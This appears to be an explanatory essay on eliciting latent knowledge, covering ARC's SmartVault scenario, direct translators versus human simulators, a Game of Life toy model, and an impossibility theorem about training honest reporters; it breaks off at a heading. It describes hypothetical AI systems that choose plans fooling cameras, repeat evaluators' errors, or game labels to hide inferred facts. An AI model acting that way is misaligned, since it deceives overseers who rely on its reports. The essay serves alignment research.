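# Specifying an honest mechanism inside a neural network

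## What is a reference mechanism, and why would anyone want one?

A reference mechanism is a description of the internal computation that ought to produce some behaviour of a neural network, precise enough for researchers to compare an actual network with it. The behaviour discussed here is mainly honest answering, in which a person asks an AI system a question about the world and the system reports what it has worked out. People can check many such answers against the facts, but doing so does not establish how the system arrived at them.

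Suppose a model is given several days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People check a thousand of its answers and find them all correct. Two different computations could produce those answers. The model may infer what will happen and put it into words, or it may use that inference to predict what a person labelling the footage would write, and output the prediction. Both computations give the same answer wherever the labellers are right. But if the model has inferred that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, and the labellers would miss it, the model's answer mentions the blackmail under the first computation and not under the second. The blackmail example comes from Paul Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), one of the posts that began this line of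 research.

The thousand correct answers do carry some information. If the questions are a random sample from some pool, a clean run of a thousand puts the error rate on that pool below about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But the pool holds only questions that people could check. As evidence between the two computations, the run is worth nothing. Call the computations $A$ and $B$ and the thousand answers $D$. Each computation predicts $D$ with certainty, so Bayes' rule gives

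$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=1\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The test should not change the odds anyone gave beforehand, and neither should a million more questions of the same kind. Holden Karnofsky described the same ambiguity in *AI alignment research links* and was unsure how much it would matter in practice. He worried that experiments might never reveal it, since a model that gives the answers a human judge would give "could pass lots of tests" without being truthful when it matters.

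### Evidence for the right computation

Positive assurance is evidence that a behaviour comes from the intended computation. In much safety testing, researchers instead look for a hidden goal, a lie or a planted trigger, and report whether they found one. Finding nothing is also evidence, but only that the problem they looked for is absent. Suppose an audit would catch a hidden goal with probability $p$ if the model had one, and never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by $1-p$. If the odds were even before the audit and $p = 0.8$, the probability of a hidden goal falls from one half to one sixth.

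The weak point is $p$. Auditors can estimate it using models in which a colleague has planted a fault, but they can't estimate it for kinds of fault that no one has thought of.

Alice's case adds another difficulty, because a model that predicts the labeller need not have a hidden goal. Christiano noted that a model that games its training signal is closely related to a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in training in order to gain influence later. But he thought the worry made sense even if the model had no such aim. An auditor could search such a model for hidden goals, correctly find none, and still get answers that leave out the blackmail.

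Positive assurance doesn't require a list of every way a model might go wrong, but someone does have to state the right way for it to work, in terms that apply to the inside of a network. That has turned out to be hard. The statement can also be so loose that almost any network fits it, and then a match means very little.

Such evidence would go into a larger argument that engineers in other fields already call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI developers now speak of safety cases for training as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, and treats full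 safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

### The vocabulary

Philosophers of science have argued for decades over what a mechanism is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many of them now share a minimal definition, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for the phenomenon. In the greenhouse effect, the parts include the sun, the Earth and certain gases. The Earth radiates in the infrared, the gases absorb that radiation, and their arrangement around the planet traps the heat.

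A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and the numbers that each layer computes are called its activations. A feature is a property that the activations encode in some regular way, often as a direction in the space of possible activations. One feature might be "this sentence is in French". A circuit is a group of features, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out a recognisable step of the computation. To find out whether the activations contain certain information, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts it from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers need an intervention, in which they replace or remove part of the network's internal state or weights and see what changes downstream.

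Truthfulness means saying what is true, while honesty means saying what one believes to be true. A witness who misremembers a car's colour can be honest but wrong, and a liar with bad information may tell the truth by accident. The training answers in Alice's case measure truthfulness, and only as far as the labellers can judge it. Researchers who want a reference mechanism mostly want honesty, because no method of reading a model can extract facts that the model never worked out.

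### The SmartVault

The best-known statement of the problem is a scenario in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond, has so many sensors and actuators that its human owners cannot work out how to combine them to stop a skilled thief, so they build an AI system to do it.

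The core of the system is a predictor, the part of a model that works out what is happening and what the sensors will show. It predicts future camera footage from the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for action sequences whose predicted footage that model rates highly.

Some of those sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will still show a diamond on its pedestal, so these sequences are rated highly. Christiano and colleagues infer that the predictor must in some sense "know" (their quotation marks) about the tampering, because otherwise it could not have forecast what the camera would show once the picture stopped matching the room. They call this latent knowledge, meaning information about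 the world that is in a model's internal state but not in its observable outputs. The inference is a good reason to expect the information to be somewhere in the computation, but a weaker reason to expect it to be in one place or easy to extract.

ARC's proposed remedy is to add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. The designers would ask it, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If it honestly answered "no", they could reject a plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

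The designers can train the reporter only on scenes that people understand. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is crude enough for the raters to spot. The ambiguity about Alice then returns. A direct translator maps the predictor's own picture of the world into human terms, while a human simulator reports what a person would believe from the footage. The two agree on all of these scenes, so their training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is identical. They disagree when the tampering is too subtle for people to see, and the owners wanted a reporter for those scenes.

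Christiano and colleagues think that installing more cameras, and having them watch each other, is sensible but not enough. It may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and if it works, that is only by luck with the particular system. They also think it is dangerous for people to be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system while that system searches for plans that happen to fool the sensors. Another option is to avoid building AI that picks plans too complex for people to follow, but Christiano and colleagues reply that if such systems turn out to be very effective, somebody will probably build one.

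The question about the diamond is deliberately easy. It concerns a plain fact about a room, which people can easily discuss, and answering it requires no view about what the AI is "trying" to do. If no one can say what would make an answer to this question honest, no one can say it for harder questions either.

### Where the idea came from

Christiano posed the problem earlier in 2021, without the diamond. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* he described the model he wanted as having two parts: a model of the world with a procedure for drawing inferences from it, and a translation between that world-model and natural language. The model he feared has a similar world-model, plus knowledge of how the training answers were produced, and it answers questions by predicting what that process would produce. His description of the model he wanted is already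 an outline of a reference mechanism, because it specifies the components of the desired computation and how they connect.

Christiano gave two reasons why training might deliver the wrong model. A good world-model already contains people, so predicting their answers may take little extra machinery, whereas a translation has to encode a great deal about what words mean. Labellers also sometimes make mistakes, so a model that predicts their answers will fit the training labels better than an honest one. He proposed a training scheme to counter both problems, but said that almost none of its specifics were likely to last. He did not know whether this was a minor special case of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or one of its core difficulties. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a later post that grew out of work with him, identified many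 further problems with the scheme and patches for some of them.

His next post, Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), named the two outcomes. The "intended policy" answers honestly to the best of its ability. The "instrumental policy" answers well only because good answers keep the loss low, and predicting the labeller is one way to keep it low. He argued that changing the loss function wouldn't solve the problem, because a model could learn to game the new one and would then generalise badly wherever people can't tell a good answerer from a bad one.

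Christiano also described a divided field. From seven years of conversations, he had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists were counting on smart models to generalise in the honest way. Many alignment researchers, though, were very sceptical of the entire project. He said he disagreed with the sceptics mainly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard. The SmartVault seems to be an attempt at such a case. ARC announced the report in *ARC's first technical report*, which described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC hoped to have made significant progress by the end of 2022, or at least to know clearly why the problem was hard.

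Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, reached a similar demand by thinking about how to judge plans for training advanced AI. *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* (2021) proposes that anyone with such a plan should write a "training story" for it. The story has two parts: a training goal, which describes the kind of algorithm the finished model should run, and a training rationale, which explains why training should produce that algorithm. According to one reader's published notes on the post, the story needs enough mechanistic detail to show how the model will generalise. "A model that answers honestly" would be inadequate as a goal because it describes a behaviour without specifying the algorithm behind it.

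*A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* (2022), written for a research training programme and not vetted by Hubinger, applies the format to existing proposals. One of them combines transparency tools with reinforcement learning in environments that reward cooperation. The distillation's author found only vague behavioural arguments that the resulting AI would cooperate, and no conception of an internal algorithm in which the cooperation would be robust. For another proposal, a system that learns to imitate a human who can consult the system itself, the author could at least sketch how the model might work internally. In this sketch, the inputs combine into a world-model, linear combinations of activations correspond to confidence in particular beliefs, and the model combines the question with that world-model to produce an answer.

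### What a usable specification must supply

A sketch of that kind is some way from anything a researcher could check against a trained network. A specification that someone can use has to supply three things:

1. A description of the computation: which quantities the model works out, and how each depends on the others.
2. A rule for locating that computation in a network, so that each quantity in the description has definite activations or weights that carry it.
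3. A test that can fail: a measurement or an intervention whose result the description predicts, and which would come out differently in a network that worked some other way.

In the SmartVault, the description might be that the model computes the diamond's location and derives its answer from it. The rule might match that location to a particular direction in one layer's activations. For the test, a researcher could overwrite that direction to encode "outside the building", leave the predicted footage unchanged, and ask about the diamond again. If the reporter still answers "yes", the specification is wrong about this network.

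Without the second item, a description is not a claim about any particular network, so no experiment could contradict it. A rule with no limits is just as bad, because a researcher who can pick any function of the activations after the fact can find almost anything in them.

James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, set a comparable standard for mechanisms in general in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an acceptable model of a mechanism describes organised parts, each of which follows a regularity that still holds when someone intervenes on the part. Each part's regularity must be changeable without changing the others, and the model must show how the overall output would vary as a result. The minimal definition of a mechanism does not require separable parts, and other philosophers require only that the parts be nearly separable. This matters for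 neural networks because a network may well have a mechanism in the minimal sense, with something in it responsible for the answers, but no parts that a researcher could alter one at a time.

Christiano's two-part model partly meets the first requirement, but "a world-model and a translation" doesn't specify which activations to look at. The distillation's linear combinations of activations hint at the second, without identifying which combinations. The thousand questions about Alice don't meet the third, because both computations pass that test. Even the description was thin, and to say more about what a direct translator would translate, Christiano and colleagues had to make a specific assumption about how the predictor reasons.

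## How would an honest answerer compute differently from one that imitates a human?

They assumed that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, drawn as nodes, with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and each node has a rule giving the probability of its possible values for any values of its parents. Multiplying the rules together gives the probability of a complete story, in which every variable has a value:

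$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i\mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

In a small net for the vault, "a robber gets in" might point to "the diamond is in the room", which points to "the camera shows a diamond". The probability that a robber gets in and takes the diamond, and that the camera then shows an empty pedestal, is the product of three numbers, one from each node.

Working forwards through such a net is easy, because a computer can start at the top and draw a value for each node in turn. Working backwards, which is called inference, means starting from an observation and computing how probable each hidden cause is. This requires weighing every explanation that could have produced the observation. Christiano and colleagues ask readers to imagine the predictor listing every possible world and computing its probability, though they think an approximate method would be more realistic.

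### Two nets and two reporters

The predictor's net has the action sequence at the top and the two parts of the video at the bottom. The nodes in between can be as broad as "is the diamond in the room?" or as narrow as the voltage on one wire. The predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video at their actual values, then computes a joint distribution over all the other nodes, which gives a probability to every combination of their values. It outputs the part of this distribution that concerns the rest of the video. If it forecasts a diamond on screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in the joint distribution.

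The people who label the training data have their own net, with different nodes. They see the actions and both parts of the video, infer a joint distribution over their nodes, and answer a question by looking at the nodes it concerns.

For each human node, the direct translator has a function that takes some of the predictor's nodes as input. For example, the human net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a node for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. The function searches these points for the diamond and returns the human value that covers its location. Once the human nodes have values, the reporter answers from them as a person would.

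The human simulator copies only the actions, the first part of the video and the predicted second part. It then runs the human's inference on these to fill in the rest of the human net. Its human nodes therefore hold what a person would believe after watching the video, whereas the translator's hold what a person ought to believe given everything the predictor has inferred.

### An example with numbers

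The numbers here are invented for illustration. Take a clip whose second part shows the diamond on its pedestal. Let $p$ be the probability, judged from the actions alone, that the diamond is still there. Let $q$ be the probability that the video shows a diamond even though the real one has gone, and assume the video always shows the diamond if it is there. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{video shows diamond})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

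In an ordinary clip, a burglar forces the door and the vault acts to stop him. The predictor and a human viewer both put $p$ at 0.5 and $q$ at 0.01, so both get $0.5/0.505 \approx 0.99$.

In a tampered clip, the actions include harmless-looking memory operations that freeze the camera's picture while the diamond leaves the building. The predictor's net represents this mechanism, so its $p$ is 0.1 and its $q$ is 1. The footage then carries no information about the diamond, so the result is 0.10. The viewer sees nothing odd in the actions and uses the same values as before.

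| Clip | Predictor's $p$ and $q$ | Viewer's $p$ and $q$ | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 and 0.01 | 0.5 and 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Tampered | 0.1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The translator's 0.10 is honest whether or not the diamond has really gone, because it is the figure the predictor arrived at.

A researcher could also tell the two reporters apart by overwriting the diamond's location in the model without changing the predicted footage. For the tampered clip, setting the location back to the pedestal would raise the translator's answer from 0.10 to 1 and leave the simulator's at 0.99.

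### The same contrast in symbols

An earlier post by Christiano, *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, writes each reporter as a one-line formula. The human's world-model has a set $S$ of possible histories of the world, a probability distribution $P$ over them, and a function $O$ that gives what the cameras would record in each history. The AI's world-model has the same form, with its own $S'$, $P'$ and $O'$. Both models deal in the same recordings, and a function called Answer takes a question and a distribution over human histories and returns a reply. For a question $q$ and a recording $\omega$,

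$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;c(P'(s'\mid O'(s')=\omega))\big),$$

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;P(s\mid O(s)=\omega)\big).$$

In the first formula, the AI does inference in its own model, and the map $c$ turns the result into human terms. The second formula has no $c$ and no primed symbols, so what the AI has worked out can affect the reply only through the recording $\omega$.

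The simulator has an implicit map between the two models. It takes an AI history, predicts what the cameras would record, and returns the human histories that best explain that recording. The post compares this indirect map with the intended map $c$ in two situations, one in which a cat is really in the room and one in which someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. The intended map sends each situation to its human counterpart, while the indirect map sends both to "there is a cat". The human model allows for a hacked camera, but a real cat is a far more likely explanation of this recording.

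Christiano says in the post that he doesn't think human cognition works like this. He wanted an example that would be difficult for existing methods, and he hoped more realistic settings would be difficult in the same way.

### A universe where the map is known

Nearly all the difficulty lies in specifying the map $c$. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues describe a toy universe in which they can specify it exactly.

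The universe is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

The people in this example can't see individual cells. They see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. From the way these counts change they have built up a physics of objects:

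| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | varies | grows and shrinks at random | two objects collide |
| Stable | varies | stays still | Active settles, on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | stays still | Active decays, on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | moves back and forth | Active decays, on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | flickers | Active decays, on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | moves diagonally | Active emits it, on 2% of steps |
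| E | 13 | moves along a row or column | Active emits it, on 0.1% of steps |

D is the pattern that players of the game call a glider. "Active" and "Stable" are catch-all categories for whatever people can't identify.

The predictor's internal state is a list of complete cell histories, all obeying the rules, with a probability for each. It infers by removing every history whose counts disagree with the counts observed so far, then rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The human does the same with histories of objects, starting from a prior in which objects are unlikely to depart from their usual behavior.

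Every question has the form "what is the probability that this place contains this object at this time?" The printed pseudocode has a few slips. In one of them, the human's inference starts from the predictor's prior, where the text calls for the human's own. With the slips corrected and the names changed, the intended translator comes to this:

```
translator(belief, object, place, time):
    pattern = cells_for(object)
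    total = 0
    for each history, prob in belief:
        if history[time] has pattern at place:
            total = total + prob
    return total
```

Here `belief` is the predictor's list of cell histories. The first line of the body looks up which cells make up the object. The loop then goes through the histories, checks whether those cells are at the right place at the right time, and adds up the probability of the histories where they are.

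The human simulator starts from the same list:

```
simulator(belief, object, place, time):
    total = 0
    for each history, prob in belief:
        counts = block_counts(history)
        for each story, weight in human_inference(counts):
            if story[time] has object at place:
                total = total + prob * weight
    return total
```

This program reduces each cell history to its block counts and passes them to the human's inference, which returns a list of object stories with a weight for each. It then looks for the object in those stories, and never checks the cells. Grouping together all the cell histories that have the same counts $\omega$ turns the simulator's answer into

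$$\sum_{\omega} P_{\text{AI}}(\omega)\;P_{\text{human}}(\text{object is there}\mid\omega).$$

If two states of the predictor imply the same probabilities for the counts, the simulator must give the same answer in both, however much the states differ about the cells. This condition defines what it means for a reporter to use only the observations.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* works through a case of tampering, which the appendix does not. It is a set of working notes from a week spent with Christiano, and ARC's report later superseded it. In its version, people recognise still life, gliders and "soup", meaning patches that keep changing in a seemingly random way. They test whether a region is empty by sending a glider through it and seeing whether it comes out the other side. They guard the glider's path with thick walls of still life, because contact with soup could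 knock it off course. An adversary then converts part of a wall into soup that regulates its own cell count, so that the totals match those of an intact wall. The simulator reports still life, while a translator checks the cells and reports soup.

### What the toy version assumes

Very little other writing on honesty in AI systems is as specific as the appendix. It outlines honest answering as a short program, with several functions left as comments, and gives a rival program that differs at identifiable lines. Someone who wrote the missing functions could run both programs on a small enough grid and see them give different answers about the disguised soup.

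This specification assumes away most of what makes a real network hard to read. The predictor's state is already divided into histories, each with a probability, so nobody has to find them among millions of activations. Its method of inference is also known and exact. Exact inference is possible in principle, but a single block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, far too many to list.

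The largest assumption is the lookup that the code above calls `cells_for`. In the appendix, this function contains only a comment saying that it returns the right pattern. Writing it would take some work even for this game. A glider cycles through four shapes as it travels, so the entry for D needs four patterns for each direction of travel. "Active" and "Stable" have no fixed pattern, so they would need a test on the cells, such as whether a region stays the same from one step to the next. Still, anyone who knows the game could fill in every entry and defend it.

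Nobody has a table like this for diamonds and the internal state of a trained network. Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they have no precise way to specify what the translating functions should do in general, or even why anyone should expect them to exist. They offer an intuition instead. Both nets predict well, presumably because each corresponds in some way to reality, so a translation could go from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human's net. The intuition may well be right, but it doesn't supply anything to look for in a network. (What to do when one side simply lacks the other's concepts is a further problem.)

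*Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), returns to the same toy universe with a different method. It tries to identify gliders inside a model by searching for the "reason" for particular correlations in the model's output. ARC expects the same procedure to apply to finding a strawberry in a model of quantum field theory.

### Real predictors are messier

ARC uses a Bayes net as a simple case, but expects a real predictor to mix several methods. Such a predictor might exploit simple correlations, use different models for different situations, reason deductively, or learn new things while it runs. ARC keeps the simple case because it wants a training method that produces an honest reporter however the predictor works, so a method that fails on a Bayes net has failed. ARC also thinks a messy predictor would probably use something like Bayes-net inference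 for part of its reasoning, and that it would be strange for a method to work on messy predictors but fail on a simple one. The researchers tried several other simple cases, including deduction in propositional logic in an earlier draft, and found similar problems in all of them.

They do allow that messiness could change the size at which a method starts to fail. In what they call a caricature, a method that works for Bayes nets of up to $10^9$ parameters might also work for a messy AI of up to $10^{12}$, because most of the messy AI's parameters wouldn't belong to a single model of the world.

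This is a good argument for rejecting training methods, since one clear failure is enough to rule one out. But a reference mechanism has to describe an actual trained network, and knowing what honesty would look like in a Bayes net doesn't show which parts of that network to compare with it. Christiano and colleagues list "defining 'honesty'" among the things their report does not attempt.

### A simulator that borrows the predictor's model of people

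The simulators described so far contain their own copy of the human's prior and inference, and take only the observations from the predictor. Christiano had noted in his first posts on the problem that if the predictor already models people, the simulator can reuse that model and needs much less machinery of its own. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions such as "what is Bob thinking right now?" This AI has to predict people to do its main job. Christiano and colleagues think this kind of sharing is almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter train together.

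A human simulator that borrows the viewer's conclusion from the predictor is harder to rule out when specifying honest answering than one that works out the conclusion itself. The predictor's net may contain a node for what a person watching the clip would conclude. On the tampered clip, the node for the diamond gives 0.10 and the node for the viewer's conclusion gives 0.99. A reporter that reads the second node is a human simulator, but it closely resembles a translator because it takes a value from inside the predictor and puts it into words. A specification that required only that the answer come from the predictor's internal variables, and not from the footage, would allow this reporter.

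An intervention can miss it too. A researcher who mistook the viewer's node for the diamond's could overwrite it with "gone", hold the footage fixed, and see the reporter's answer change as expected. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar worry about interpretability research, in which someone might find a neuron for "the human thinks there is a diamond". They suggest that its relationships to other neurons might reveal what it represents. In the vault, the relevant relationship is the order of the arrows, which run from the diamond to the footage to the viewer's conclusion. On an ordinary clip, overwriting the diamond's node with "gone" and letting the predictor recompute should remove the diamond from the predicted video, while overwriting the viewer's conclusion should leave the video unchanged. To specify the direct translator, we therefore have to state where its variables sit in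 the predictor's causal chain, as well as that the answer depends on them.

The toy universe can't represent a borrowing simulator because its humans and cameras aren't made of cells. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* acknowledges that humans and cameras are part of the real world, and says that including them would probably make the problem harder.

ARC focused on the simulator that builds its own model of people. A method that stops a reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people wouldn't stop it from building one, which could still be simpler than translating. The self-built version is also more general, since it can arise even when the predictor's subject matter doesn't include people. Christiano and colleagues considered whether a model of people inside the predictor might instead help the honest reporter, but doubted it. Both reporters fully determine how the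 human answers questions, so that part of the predictor gives neither an advantage, and the comparison depends on the rest of the predictor.

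## Can training select the honest computation when both give the same answers?

A direct translator and a human simulator that agree on every training question have the same loss, so training on answers alone gives no reason to expect one over the other. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this observation as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The theorem required a definition of honesty, which can be written as a single inequality.

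### Honesty as an inequality

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to describe training. These are Bayes nets with three kinds of node. Chance nodes represent facts about the environment, decision nodes represent an agent's choices, and utility nodes represent the score that training is meant to raise. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent observes the variable before choosing.

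Their running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. Three chance nodes hold measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, with arrows to the decision node $D$, which is the answer. Another chance node, $Y$, represents whether the sun is shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it. But nobody measures sunshine itself, and the developers can't score an answer against something they don't observe, so the diagram has no arrow from $Y$ to the utility node.

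A change in conditions is a change in the rule at one or more nodes. For example, the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". In this framework, an agent is a function that takes any such change and returns a policy (a rule for choosing answers). An agent is robustly capable if its policy is optimal after every change. If the developers score the answers against a second weather station, a robustly capable agent stops repeating "no wind" once it learns about the jam and infers the wind from the other measurements.

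The environment has a true diagram, $\mathcal{M}^*$, and the agent has its own, $\mathcal{M}^A$, which represents its beliefs. An answer $D=y$ to a question about $Y$ is truthful if $Y=y$. It is honest if, for every other value $v$ that $Y$ could take,

$$P_A(y\mid o)\;\ge\;P_A(v\mid o),$$

where $o$ is everything the agent observes and $P_A$ is the probability that its own diagram assigns to a value of $Y$. In words, an honest answer is the agent's own best guess. An agent that puts the chance of sunshine at 0.6 is honest if it answers "the sun is shining". Someone who wanted the probability itself would need a different definition, as the paper acknowledges.

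Friedl and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an honest answer may be false. The agent's observations may mislead it, as when a football referee accepts a rare wrong call from a linesman. Or its model of the world may be wrong, as when the referee overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes someone has bribed the linesman.

### What the theorems establish

Theorem 4.1 shows that the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones when the agent's observations settle the value of $Y$ and the agent is capable enough. The proof uses an earlier result by two of the paper's authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, that an agent which performs well under every change of conditions must have learned an accurate model of its environment. If the agent's score falls short of the best possible by at most $\delta$, its probabilities are wrong by at most $C\delta$ for some constant $C$. Where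 the observations settle $Y$, the true diagram gives the correct value a probability of 1, so the agent gives it at least $1-C\delta$. The correct value is therefore the agent's best guess once $C\delta$ is below one half.

The condition on observations is strict. In the tampered SmartVault clip, the predictor assigned a probability of only 0.10 to the diamond being present, so the theorem wouldn't apply. But rewarding correct answers encourages honesty in more cases than the theorem covers, since an agent that earns a point for each correct answer does best by always giving its best guess.

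A single transaction can be designed to reward honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, your best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. But the auctioneer has to hand over the item every time. Friedl and colleagues point out that a deployed AI may gain nothing from an honest answer, so training has to produce a system that stays honest anyway.

Developers can also reward only the answers they judge to be correct. To represent this, the paper adds a node $E$ for the evaluator's best guess, and the agent scores 1 if $D=E$ and 0 otherwise. An agent that always reports this guess is an evaluation simulator, which is a broader name for the human simulator, since the evaluator might be an automated check.

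Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. Suppose an engineer labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect. If she mislabels one in ten at random, the agent can't predict which ones, so its best guess about her label is still the true label. If she always passes code with a certain subtle bug, an agent that spots the bug scores higher by calling the code correct. Every robustly capable agent will do this, and so will be dishonest.

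Christiano and colleagues had already noted that mistaken labels favour the human simulator. They thought that even if training could tolerate only one mistake in a billion, developers might not need to take that much care over every label. If a handful of labels changed which reporter training produced, they would have an unusually large influence on the reporter's answers to confusing questions, so an algorithm might be able to find them.

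Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result, applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but would make some elsewhere. In training, the same answers are optimal whether scoring rewards the most probable truth or rewards matching the evaluator. An agent that is optimal for matching the evaluator under all conditions therefore gets full marks in training, so a training strategy that might return any agent with full marks might return this one. Outside training, this agent repeats the evaluator's errors.

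### How far the impossibility reaches

The theorem shows that training may produce the simulator, but not how likely that is. By the same reasoning, training may produce the honest agent. The result depends almost entirely on the premise that the strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that it may return any of them "for all the developers know". Given that premise, the proof only has to show that the simulator is robustly capable, which ARC had already argued informally in 2021. The definitions seem more useful than the theorem.

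The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent. But a strategy that scores only behaviour may not be indifferent. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, may favour some networks over others with the same loss, perhaps because they are simpler or closer to the starting weights. If someone showed that it favours honest networks, the theorem would no longer apply, even with the same training.

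The framework also leaves out the network's internals. It treats an agent only as a function from conditions to policies, and its inequality defines honest answering without identifying which activations hold the diagram $\mathcal{M}^A$. The theorem doesn't rule out strategies that select for internal structure, and the paper suggests future work on using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

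Finally, the agent and the developers share variables, and every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables, so a direct translator would have nothing to translate. This strengthens the result in one way, since the ambiguity arises even when no translation is needed. But it also makes the framework a poor guide to which reporter training would select. If an honest answer only requires reading off a variable, even a crude preference for simple reporters might be enough to select the honest one. ARC was interested in cases where translation is difficult.

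### Penalties on the reporter's structure

Christiano and colleagues tried to supply the missing preference by adding a penalty to the training objective:

$$\text{loss on answers}+\lambda\cdot\text{penalty}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, training selects the one with the lower penalty. The researchers treated the work as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a predictor for which that strategy would select the human simulator. The breaker needs only one conceivable predictor to win the round.

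The obvious first approach is to penalize complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works, while a translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. But the translator can grow with the predictor, and the simulator's size depends only on the human model. If the predictor reasons about fields, a translator may have to identify atoms, then molecules, then rigid bodies before it can count the people in a room.

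The Game of Life makes this comparison concrete. The translator's lookup table must store the cells that make up each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only how each object behaves, such as "moves diagonally", and that description grows more slowly. For a glider of five cells the table is tiny, but for objects of many thousands of cells it could be larger than the entire human model. (This assumes that the patterns are irregular. A large pattern made of repeating pieces would have a short description too.)

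Penalizing computation time might favor the translator because it can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to do inference in the human's net to answer even one question. Translation can still be slow if the predictor is enormous. With $10^{13}$ nodes, answering almost any question might mean looking at many of them. If the inference problems in the training set are fairly easy for a human model, the simulator's computation time stays fixed however large the predictor becomes. Harder problems might help, but only if the translator can solve them. Neither reporter could decode an encrypted message, for instance. ARC found this counterexample less decisive than the one for complexity, and left open whether a clever dataset could give the translator a lasting advantage in speed.

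Another idea is to penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, and a simulator needs the video. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. A translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it will happen, but a simulator also needs the later prediction of whether the viewer will see the rip. The penalty has to count the reporter's own computation as well, or the reporter could avoid it by recomputing everything from the predictor's inputs.

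In the counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, then carries out the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once he has tampered with the camera, it is clear that the viewer will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will steal it. Consider a reporter that outputs "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be in the room or that the viewer will think so. It can stop earlier than an honest reporter, so the penalty favours it if the shortcut ever saves computation in training. This case also complicates identifying a translator by the position of its variables in the predictor's causal chain. The viewer's belief comes after the theft in the world, but the predictor can determine it sooner, so the order of computation is an unreliable guide to the order of causes.

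ARC also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect the diamond by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, which would be meaningless in any other net. A simulator needs only the nodes that hold the video, so it would work with any predictor that represents video in the same way. But a simulator could also include a description of one predictor and give nonsensical answers when used with any other, which would make it just as specific as a translator. The added description could be short even for a large predictor, such as a model of physics with vast numbers of atoms but only a few laws.

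#### Suspicious correlations

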